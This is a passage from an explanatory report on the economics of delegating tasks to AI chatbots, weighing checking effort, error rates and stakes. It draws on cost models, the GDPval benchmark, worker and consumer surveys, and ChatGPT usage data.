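When a missed error wastes 60 minutes, the user delegates however long checking takes, but skips the check if it takes more than 5.4 minutes. When a missed error wastes 300 minutes, the user stops delegating if a check takes more than 16.6 minutes. Slow checking therefore discourages delegation only when a missed error would waste a lot of time; otherwise, the user delegates without checking. At 1,200 minutes, delegation wouldn't be worthwhile even if checking took no time, because the user would still miss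 an error in 2% of tasks, which adds an average of 24 minutes per task.

The rule of delegating only what is easy to check can give bad advice because it ignores the consequences of a missed error. If a 30-minute task takes 20 minutes to check, the verification asymmetry is small, so the rule advises against delegating. That is right if a missed error would waste 300 minutes, but wrong if it would waste 60. Someone idly curious about how a street got its name can reasonably ask a chatbot without checking the archive. For the two medicines, a proper check takes about as long as finding out without a chatbot, so delegating and then checking can never save effort. The user has to either trust the answer or ask the pharmacist, and asking the pharmacist is better because a wrong answer could cause harm.

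The results also depend on how much work a caught error causes. If a missed error wastes 300 minutes but the user can repair a caught one in 5 minutes instead of redoing the whole task, delegating with a 20-minute check takes an average of 28.9 minutes, slightly less than working by hand.

A more accurate AI can also change which option is best. If it were right 95% of the time, accepting its answers unchecked would take 17 minutes on average at the same stakes, less than either alternative. The user would save 13 minutes per task compared with working by hand, but 5% of the finished work would be wrong, up from none.

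### Choosing how hard to check

The check in this example is all or nothing. In the model that Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, a worker chooses both d, the probability of delegating a task, and s, the effort put into checking the AI's answer. Both run from 0 to 1. If W is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand and A is the chance that the AI gets it right, the chance of a right result is

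(1 − d)W + dA + d(1 − A)φ(s)W.

The three parts of this sum are the ways to succeed. The worker does the task correctly by hand, the AI does it correctly, or the AI makes an error that the worker notices and then fixes by redoing the task. The detection function φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s reveals an error. The worker's average cost is

(1 − d)H + d[P + V(s) + (1 − A)φ(s)H],

where H is the cost of doing the task by hand, P the cost of having the AI do it, and V(s) the cost of the check. The worker maximises the expected benefit of success minus the expected loss from failure and this cost. The 30-minute task is a special case in which W is 1, A is 0.8 and the only available check has a φ of 0.9.

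A common choice for the detection function is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the worker is at finding errors. With an α of 2, half effort catches 63% of errors and full effort 86%, so the second half of the effort adds much less than the first. Huang and colleagues assume that checking gets harder as it goes deeper, since a worker can spot glaring errors quickly but has to recompute results or consult someone to find the rest.

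In this model, a small difference in checking ability can change the best choice from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes at a constant rate as d increases. The worker should delegate everything if that rate is positive and nothing if it is negative. Getting slightly better at checking can move the rate from just below zero to just above it.

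Huang and colleagues give a numerical example in arbitrary units, using a slightly different detection function of the same general shape. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. For a fast worker, doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, and so does a full check. This worker should switch from doing every task by hand to delegating every task when α rises above about 0.352. Just above that value, they check with three-quarters of full effort and catch about 35% of the AI's errors. Their success rate falls from 75% to 74%, but their average effort falls from 1 unit to 0.87.

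At the switching point, both ways of working are equally good for the worker, so two colleagues with nearly the same ability could work in completely different ways and be almost equally well off. The jump depends on the assumption that delegating more of the work never becomes harder. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows faster and faster as d increases, some workers did best by delegating only part of the time, and the transition became smoother.

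Workers who are slow at the task do best to delegate it, and they should check the result only if they are good enough at finding errors. Working by hand is best only for people who are fast at the task and poor at checking an AI's version of it.

As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's output, while the AI alone did so in 14. According to the model, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better to work alone, but that estimate rests on a difference of a single case. The clinician's recorded time was longer with the AI, and became shorter only after Huang and colleagues subtracted the estimated time spent on data entry and handling the interface. They also excluded cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule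 a correct AI, so the fit leaves out underreliance.

The best amount of checking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Lijo (2026) gives an example in *Counting the Bandages*, using the exponential detection function. An error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and counts as a loss of 600 minutes if missed. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. The best check lasts about 16 minutes if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time.

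In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error, because the user checks a better AI's work less. Over this range, a more accurate AI saves the user time without making the finished work more accurate. Easier checking would save time and also make the finished work more accurate. The exact result depends on the shape of the detection function. With other shapes, Lijo found that the share of missed errors drifts as the AI improves.

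### When the worker gains and the employer loses

In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, about twice as much as the worker does. The employer also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, for instance through pay. One slow worker needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand and is also poor at finding errors. If this worker delegates without checking, the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. The worker loses 1.4 units on average from the extra failures but saves 2.5 units of effort, and so ends up 1.1 better off. The employer loses 2.6 from the extra failures and gets back only 0.75 from the saved effort, so it ends up 1.85 worse off.

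The worker in this case judges the AI correctly, but enjoys most of the saved effort and bears a small part of the harm from its errors. The fast worker who has just crossed the switching point also leaves the employer slightly worse off by delegating. With these numbers, that worker's delegation benefits the employer only once α reaches about 0.39.

Giving workers a better AI can leave their employer worse off. A fast worker who is poor at checking does the task by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the same worker does best to delegate without checking. The worker then gains 0.3 units, while the employer loses 1 unit.

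Paying people to check also costs more as the AI gets better. Suppose an employer pays workers a bonus for each correct result but can't see whether they check. Checking earns a worker more only when the AI has made an error. If errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be ten times as large to make the same check worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. This result generalises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises for managers.

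An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly. In Huang and colleagues' model, even a small reward for checking leads more workers to check and shrinks the range of cases in which the employer loses. Someone using a chatbot for their own affairs doesn't have this conflict of interest, since they do the checking and bear the loss from any mistake. The conflict returns when someone else bears the loss, such as the person who receives a badly translated message.

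### Reviewing and redoing professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation with times from professional work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of computer-based tasks from 44 occupations, written by people who do those jobs. For the 220 tasks in the calculation, experts estimated that they took an average of 404 minutes by hand, and other experts reviewed those estimates. Assessing an AI's version took an expert 109 minutes.

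OpenAI reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that this counts only the time and price of running the AI. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and an expert took 90 times as long.

Patwardhan and colleagues then included the expert's time. In their first scenario, an expert gets one draft from the AI, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. A draft counted as good enough if graders preferred it to a human expert's version, as they did for 39% of GPT-5's drafts. On average, this takes 4.5 minutes for the draft, 109 for the review, and 0.61 × 404 for work by hand, or about 360 minutes in total, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand from the start. In the second scenario, the expert keeps requesting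 and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough. That takes 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast.

| AI | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed of the AI alone | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one is good enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
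| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced drafts the fastest, but using it would have made the experts slower than working by hand. Reviewing a draft took 109 minutes however quickly the AI wrote it, and the experts would have had to completely redo most of GPT-4o's drafts. Asking it again and again until a draft was good enough would have more than doubled the time.

The assumption that every rejected draft means starting again is probably too pessimistic. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts most often judged them acceptable but not as good as the human's, and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If rejected drafts needed no fixing, the expert would spend only 113.5 minutes and work 3.56 times as fast. Lijo therefore puts the true figure for GPT-5 between 1.12, which assumes starting again each time, and 3.56. Even a perfect AI that answered instantly could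 make the experts only 3.7 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes.

Other assumptions favour the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues assume the review is perfect and leave out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, although experts put about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts in that category. They also don't count the time an expert would spend explaining the task, because each task came with complete written instructions. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much office work isn't, so a worker may spend far more than two minutes on the prompt.

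GPT-5 is now an old model. A newer study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), used the same 220 tasks to compare experts working alone with experts using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, including prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Their work also seems to have been better, because another AI model, GLM 5.2, working alone, matched or beat it only about half as often as it matched or beat the work of unaided experts.

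This is better evidence than the GDPval formula because the time includes whatever checking and correcting the experts actually did. However, different people worked with and without AI, so some of the difference may come from the people. An AI judge compared the finished work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. Zeinali and colleagues didn't count the errors left in the work, so their study can't show whether the experts checked enough.

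On tasks where GLM 5.2's work was at least as good as the assisted expert's, it finished in about 84% less time. That saving makes delegating without checking attractive, but to get it safely, a user would have to know in advance which tasks those were. Reviewing the work to find out would use up much of the time saved.

Neither study estimates the harm from missed errors, but Lijo shows how to compare it with the time saved. He uses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred people. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less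 than 47 minutes to put right, which is unlikely for advice that a client has paid for.

### What these calculations leave out

Doing a task by hand can make it quicker next time. Suppose the first attempt takes 30 minutes and later ones take 10. At low stakes, delegating without checking takes 14 minutes each time, so doing the task by hand takes 16 minutes longer at first, then saves 4 minutes on each repeat and breaks even after four repeats. Delegation can also erode skills, including the ones a person needs for checking. Huang and colleagues treat a worker's abilities as fixed and say they don't model learning or deskilling.

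The calculations also count every minute equally, whether or not the person enjoys the task. A person who likes writing birthday poems loses that pleasure by delegating them, even if the chatbot's poem is good and takes ten seconds to judge. Someone who dreads phoning the tax office may accept a doubtful answer from the chatbot to avoid a ten-minute call.

Averages can hide rare, large losses. In the 30-minute task, if each missed error wastes 300 minutes, a user who checks the answer still has a 2% chance of losing that time, which adds 6 minutes on average. Someone with a deadline that afternoon may reasonably spend more than 6 minutes to avoid that risk.

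Sometimes a worker can't hand over the task at all. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate from simulations that in 47% of US occupations, half or more of the tasks would take much less time with the help of today's models. They found that the main obstacles to saving more time, apart from the limits of chatbots, were privacy and proprietary systems, and making answers easier to check would remove neither obstacle.

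The simple calculation works only if the user knows how often the AI is wrong, how many errors a check catches and how much harm a missed error would do. Its most serious omission for ordinary users is probably that they may be mistaken about these things. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how misjudging an AI's capability changes workers' effort, and so whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

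Huang and colleagues also extend their model to workers who misjudge the AI. If the fast worker who is poor at checking believes the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, they delegate without checking. They expect to gain 0.3 units but lose 0.4, and the employer loses 2.3. If they underestimate the AI, they keep working by hand and may miss a benefit.

Overestimating the AI usually wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking and repair per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the AI is wrong often enough for both users to do some checking.

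Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked financial briefs for planted errors. Of the 40 briefs, 12 (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. The reviewer's instructions gave the cost of each lookup and each missed error, so people with only a vague sense of both may behave differently.

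Learning an AI's true error rate takes a lot of checking. Lijo's user can stop checking if the AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to check 352 of its answers to the same kind of task and find no errors. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices could do that, but a tenant with one question about a rent increase could not.

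## Which tasks people hand to chatbots

Most people don't know how often a chatbot gets a particular kind of task wrong, so they can't calculate the best choice before each request. If the rule describes how they choose in practice, most of the tasks they give chatbots will have answers that are easy to check. But they might instead pick tasks that they expect the chatbot to get right, that are dull or laborious, or where a mistake would do little harm.

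These four explanations often predict the same behaviour. Someone might ask a chatbot to cut the letter about the boiler to 100 words because the result is easy to check, because the work is tedious, because a chatbot can easily do it, or because a clumsy sentence would do little harm. Tasks for which the explanations predict different choices are more informative. Anyone can judge a birthday poem in seconds, but a person who enjoys writing poems wouldn't delegate one to avoid tedium. Translating a long letter is laborious, but a user who can't read the original language can't easily check the result.

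### What Anthropic's engineers say

The most direct testimony comes from people who build AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they used Claude at work. The interviewees described six kinds of task that they tended to delegate:

- fairly simple tasks that they knew little about, such as routine problems with Git, a tool for tracking changes to code
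- tasks whose results were easy to verify
- well-defined tasks that were separate from the rest of a project
- tasks where the quality of the code wasn't critical, such as throwaway research code
- repetitive or boring tasks
- tasks that took less time to explain to Claude than to do by hand

One engineer came close to stating the rule, praising Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". But the list also supports the other explanations. People may hand over throwaway code because the stakes are low, boring tasks because they are dull, and simple or self-contained tasks because Claude is likely to get them right. Anthropic doesn't report how many people named each criterion, so the list can't show which mattered most.

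The last criterion is how much effort it takes to ask. One engineer said they probably wouldn't bother with Claude for a task of under ten minutes. Another knew so much about their team's code that explaining it all to Claude would have taken longer than doing the work.

Survey respondents said that, on average, 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. A wish to avoid unpleasant tasks could therefore explain a large share of the work, but not the other 56%.

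More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work, although on average they used Claude in 59% of it. Some may have taken full delegation to mean no checking, and others to mean light oversight. Either way, these engineers mostly work alongside Claude and check what it produces. The effort of checking therefore matters to them, though it needn't matter to someone who accepts answers unchecked.

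Even some of these engineers delegate work they can't easily check, using Claude outside their expertise because it saves them more time there. Others prefer to use it on familiar work because they can verify the results. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way". A less experienced person could have accepted it without seeing the problem.

In records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the share of use that went to designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10% over six months, and the share that went to building new features rose from 14% to 37%. Claude Code also went from taking about 10 actions in a row without human input to about 20. Engineers seem to have delegated harder work because they expected better results rather than because checking had become easier, since longer runs usually leave more to check. Many interviewees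 described starting with simple questions and moving on to harder tasks as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute.

Ordinary users differ from these engineers. Programmers can often check code by running it or testing it automatically, but a tenant can't check a tenancy clause that way. Anthropic's staff also know a lot about how language models fail, and they get early access to new tools. The company was studying its own employees' use of its own product, and keen users may have been more likely to respond. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now old. The study shows that some skilled users consciously consider the effort of checking, but not how common this is among people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a recipe.

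### What people say they would delegate

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) developed the framework of motivation, difficulty, risk and trust that *Delegating or Doing?* later used. They collected about 1,000 responses through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated a series of statements about one of 100 tasks, which ranged from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. Respondents then chose how much AI involvement they wanted in the task, on a four-step scale from none to full automation.

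Half of the responses concerned tasks that people would do themselves. For these tasks, the amount of AI involvement people wanted correlated most strongly with their trust in the AI's ability to do the task reliably (0.52). People wanted less AI for tasks that needed social skills (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22). Neither the time and effort a task took nor the harm that failure would cause correlated significantly with their preference. In the other half, people imagined asking a qualified person to do the task, and the correlation with trust in the AI's ability was slightly higher, at 0.59.

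This supports the idea that people delegate where they expect the AI to be right, but less strongly than it appears to. Saying that an AI can do a task reliably is close to saying that one would let it do the task, and each person answered both questions within five minutes. Trust may also depend partly on how easy the answer is to check. Someone may trust a chatbot with a film title because they would notice a wrong one. The survey is also from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so most respondents were imagining an AI they had never used.

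In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. When workers were at least moderately in favour of automating a task, they selected reasons from a list. In 69% of these cases they wanted to free up time for more valuable work, and in 47% they called the task repetitive or tedious. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28). Fifty-two AI experts also rated how well current AI could do each task, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with how much workers wanted it automated.

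The weak correlation with AI capability seems to contradict Lubars and Tan, but the wording of the question may explain it. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want an AI to do a task, assuming it could do the task completely. Workers who accepted that premise had little reason to worry about errors or checking for them. The workers may also have disagreed with the experts about what AI could do.

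In arts, design and media, the average rating favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, compared with 46.1% across all occupations. Artists can often judge a picture or a sentence in seconds, which suggests that ease of checking is not their main consideration when deciding what to delegate. Some workers in these fields said they wanted help with tedious parts of their workflow but wanted to create the content themselves.

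*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of survey to everyday life. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI rated how much automation they wanted in situations such as booking travel, managing medication and writing a journal. Each person rated nine of the 45 situations, one from each area of life, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (the entire task). On average, people wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). They wanted less for medicine and physical health (1.95) and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

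Trust was again the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. When Wheeler and colleagues held the other factors constant, people who rated their trust in the AI one point higher on a five-point scale wanted about 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more if they had already used AI for the task or expected it to save them money, and slightly less if they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling.

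Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents how much a task's results affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much the task influenced the well-being of people they cared about. They found no significant effect for either question. Both questions measure how important a task is, which differs from the loss a mistake would cause. A message to a grieving friend may matter a great deal, but the sender can read it and fix any mistakes before sending it.

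The statistical model could also hide an effect of stakes, so the result doesn't show that people ignore them. Suppose people trust AI less with serious matters and therefore delegate them less. Holding trust constant would attribute this effect to trust and leave no separate effect of stakes. The model also held the area of life constant, which removes differences in stakes between, say, travel and medicine.

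None of the three surveys measured how easy an answer would be to check. Lubars and Tan asked whether people needed to understand the AI's reasons to trust it, and the answers did not correlate significantly with how much AI involvement they wanted. Shao and colleagues let workers say that a task needed "validation or oversight", and Wheeler and colleagues listed wanting more human judgment or oversight as a possible reason to reject automation. Both options concern whether someone has to check the result, rather than how much effort that takes. Shao and colleagues also remark that occupations with easily verifiable outcomes tend to need less human involvement, but their questionnaire has no rating of verifiability.

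| Explanation | Lubars and Tan, tasks people would do themselves | Shao and colleagues | Wheeler and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People expect the AI to be right | Trust in its ability: correlation of 0.52 | Experts' rating of its capability: correlation of 0.17 | Trust: 0.47 points more automation per point |
| The task is dull or laborious | Effort: not significant | Enjoyment: correlation of −0.28 | Worry about a less fulfilling life: 0.08 points less automation per point |
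| Mistakes would do little harm | Harm from failure: not significant | Measured only together with uncertainty | Importance to oneself or others: not significant |
| The answer is easy to check | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how they would like the AI to do each task. In 8.8% of the usable answers, people explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. In 3.3%, they asked for sources, reasons or proof that the AI had done what they wanted. One person wanted page numbers and a link to the exact place in each document. Most people therefore don't seem to think of checking first, though the question didn't ask about it.

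In 70.4% of the answers about translation, respondents asked the AI to do the translation itself, even though people who need a translation often can't judge it. These respondents may have expected the translation to be good, or they may have had no convenient alternative.

### Watching people choose

People don't always delegate the tasks they say they would. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use around the start of 2025. *Delegating or Doing?* avoids this problem by recording choices as people made them. The researchers built a web application for managing posts and user accounts, then gave 73 students the same 16 tasks in it. One group of 25 could click through the pages or ask an AI assistant to do the work. A second group of 25 had the same options but were told to use the assistant as much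 as possible. The remaining 23 had no assistant.

Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting records, 0.39 when reading them, 0.35 when creating them and 0.25 when updating them. These differences weren't statistically significant, although the researchers had expected students to use the assistant less when a mistake could destroy data. Use varied much more between students than between types of task. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation, and some students hardly used the assistant even in the group instructed to rely on it.

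This is weak evidence that stakes don't matter. The students were deleting records in an experiment, so a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Message counts are also a rough measure of delegation, since a student who needs three attempts to update a profile appears to delegate more than one who sends a single careful instruction to delete a record.

The study also can't show whether ease of checking affects delegation. After the assistant successfully changed something, the application usually opened the relevant page and the student could see the result at once, so most changes were easy to check. To find out, researchers would need to make checking easy for some tasks or students and hard for others.

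Respondents to Lubars and Tan's survey agreed very little about how much AI involvement they wanted in a given task, and housecleaning was among the tasks they disagreed about most. In Shao and colleagues' survey, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much automation workers wanted. The rest came from differences between workers and random variation in their answers. Task differences accounted for about 40% of the variation in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had chosen those tasks partly because workers agreed about them.

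A general rule about tasks can therefore predict only part of what any one person will do. Two people with the same letter to write and the same chatbot may make different choices because one likes using AI and the other doesn't. They also need different amounts of effort to check the chatbot's letter if one writes letters for a living, and none of these studies measured that difference.

### What people ask ChatGPT

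Conversation records cover far more people and show what they actually ask for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and had a language model sort one message from each by topic. The sample excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and information-seeking made up about 24% each. Practical guidance is advice that depends on the person asking, such as a training plan for a runner. Information-seeking covers requests for facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon.

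The table below sorts some of the main uses by the easiest check that would catch the errors most likely to do harm. The shares come from Chatterji and colleagues, but the checks and the judgements of how well each use fits the rule are this report's.

| Use | Approximate share of messages | Cheapest adequate check | Fit with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing, translating or summarising text that the user supplies | 16% | Read the new version alongside the original | Good for edits to a short text of one's own, poor for most translations and long summaries |
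| Writing new text, such as a message or a story | 8% | Read it | Good if the user knows what it should say |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 7% | Look at the result | Good for most new images, mixed for analysis |
| Programming | 4% | Run the code and test it | Good for visible faults, poor for security holes |
| Mathematical calculation | 3% | Test the answer or repeat the calculation | Mixed |
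| Seeking information | 24% | Look up each important claim | Poor unless the user can recognise the answer |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10% | Compare with a textbook or a worked answer | Poor, because the learner doesn't yet know the subject |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Try it | Good if a failed attempt does no harm |

Editing one's own short text, such as the letter about the boiler, fits the rule best. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to work on text they supply. This doesn't show that people favour easy checks, because the group includes translations and summaries, and even a simple edit fits the other explanations just as well. Chatbots are good at editing, many people find it tedious, and most emails have low stakes.

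Fact-finding poorly fits the rule of giving chatbots tasks whose answers are easy to check, because checking a fact means looking it up, which is roughly what the user would have done without a chatbot. Information requests nevertheless rose from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while writing fell from 36% to 24%.

Newer OpenAI figures on ChatGPT use show a similar change. Practical advice is now the most common kind of request, at 28.1%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information-seeking at about one message in five, roughly level with writing, and reports that it has grown less than the earlier data suggested. The new series differs slightly from the earlier one for the same period, so comparing changes within each series is safer than combining the two.

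Work has also become a smaller part of consumer use. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests, and that help with decisions is now the most common work use in the United States. Advice on a decision is often hard to check because the user sees the outcome of only one option. For example, someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice will never know how the job would have gone.

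Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages between July 2024 and July 2025, while the total number of messages grew more than fivefold. The number of writing requests would therefore have more than tripled. People seem to have also added many other uses, including some that are harder to check.

Health questions are the clearest case of people asking for answers they can't easily check. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 65,689 adults on a US panel. About one in ten conversations was mainly about health and medicine, which made it the biggest of the 28 subjects, ahead of work and image-making.

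These conversations may cover anything from whether ice reduces pimples to whether two medicines are safe together, so the total doesn't show how often people take large risks. But it does show that people ask about health even when the answers are hard to check. They may expect the chatbot to be right, or find other sources of advice slow, expensive or embarrassing.

Access to doctors is a plausible reason, but one popular statistic does little to support it. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations happen outside normal clinic hours. If clinics open from nine to five on weekdays, 76% of the week falls outside those hours, or 64% if we exclude eight hours of sleep a night. So seven in ten is about what we would expect if people asked health questions whenever they were awake. The Rutgers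 data provide slightly better evidence, since health rises to about one conversation in eight at around five and six in the morning, though this could be because people who are ill sleep badly.

The records also leave out much of the work that is easiest to check. OpenAI excludes business accounts and Codex, its programming tool, from its usage data. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but they cite a study in which it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Many programmers can test the work they delegate, and they increasingly delegate it outside ordinary chatbots. A count of ChatGPT messages therefore understates how often people delegate work that is easy to check.

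Chatbot records don't show which tasks people kept for themselves. Suppose someone writes 200 emails a year and gets help with 20, but has ten health questions and asks a chatbot eight of them. Their history will contain more emails than health questions, although they delegated 10% of the emails and 80% of the questions. So even if researchers sorted every message correctly by how easy the answer is to check, they couldn't conclude from the records alone that people prefer to delegate tasks that are easy to check.

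### How well the data separate the four explanations

Changes over time avoid some of these problems, because they can show whether people delegate more of a task when the AI improves but checking stays about as easy. For example, anyone could judge a generated picture at a glance in 2024, but multimedia made up only 2% of ChatGPT messages that July. Its share jumped after OpenAI released new image tools in April 2025 and was just over 7% a few months later. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, it reached 7.8% after another release in April 2026 and is now the fastest-growing use. Easy checking can't explain these increases, since the pictures were already easy to judge. Better tools probably explain them, although novelty and publicity may have contributed.

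Expected accuracy is the best supported of the four explanations, given this evidence, the growth of harder tasks at Anthropic, and the results for trust in two of the surveys. People may still delegate a task because they overestimate the chatbot's accuracy.

The evidence that people delegate dull or laborious tasks is weaker but fairly consistent. Anthropic's engineers say they do this, and the workers in Shao and colleagues' survey preferred to keep tasks they enjoyed. Enjoyment also helps explain why people keep creative work that would be easy to judge. Effort seems to matter less than whether the person wants to do the task, since Lubars and Tan found no significant correlation between effort and delegation.

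It is harder to tell whether low stakes make people more willing to delegate. Engineers readily delegate throwaway code, and people want less automation for health than for travel. But survey questions that asked directly about consequences showed no clear effect, and the students delegated deletion about as readily as reading. Those measures were poor, so they don't show that people are indifferent to the harm from a mistake. People may also respond to high stakes by checking the answer more carefully instead of doing the task themselves.

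Some engineers say they give chatbots tasks whose results are easy to check, and a few common uses, such as editing, fit that pattern well. But people often ask for facts and health advice that they can't easily check, and they often keep creative tasks for themselves even though they could judge the results at once. This is enough to reject the idea that ease of checking decides most requests by itself. It might still have a moderate influence, as one consideration among several or as part of what people mean when they say they trust an AI with a task.

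To measure that influence directly, researchers could give all participants the same puzzles and assistant, tell them how often the assistant is right, and charge them the same penalty for a wrong answer. Half would get a quick way to check answers and half a slow one. If people with the quick check delegated more, the difference couldn't come from expected accuracy, dullness or stakes, since these would be the same for both groups. Varying the penalty as well would test the earlier calculation, in which slow checks discourage delegation only when the penalty for a missed error is large enough.

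Researchers could also use existing data, such as the data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries that accompanies OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). People who do this work could rate how long each activity takes, how much they enjoy it, how often AI gets it right, how serious a mistake would be and how hard the result is to check. Researchers could then compare these ratings with ChatGPT use, and with the time workers spend on each activity overall, to see whether people delegate a larger share of the work that is easy to check.

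## How people guess where a chatbot will be right

If people mostly give a chatbot the tasks they expect it to get right, a lot depends on how accurate their expectations are. Before sending a request, a user has to guess whether the answer will be right and how much effort it will take to check.

People underestimate how long it takes to use a chatbot, even on tiny tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one group predict how long tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medalists would take, and another group do them. The predictions for working alone were close (99 seconds, against an actual 94). With a chatbot, the predicted time was 43 seconds and the actual time was 86. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds, longer than the prediction for the whole task, and reading the answer took most of the rest.

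Using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In another of their experiments, people who had just done two tasks with a chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had used the chatbot were also more inclined to think it saved time.

### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a chatbot on every question, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

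For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change what people expected of the second. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well when it did. A wrong answer about chemistry made people revise their expectations about metabolism, for example, but a right answer about a television sitcom didn't change their expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers had more influence, with a 46% predicted chance of a revision, compared with 32% after a right answer.

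These inferences often fail. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question about income and saving but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at another puzzle with almost the same wording.

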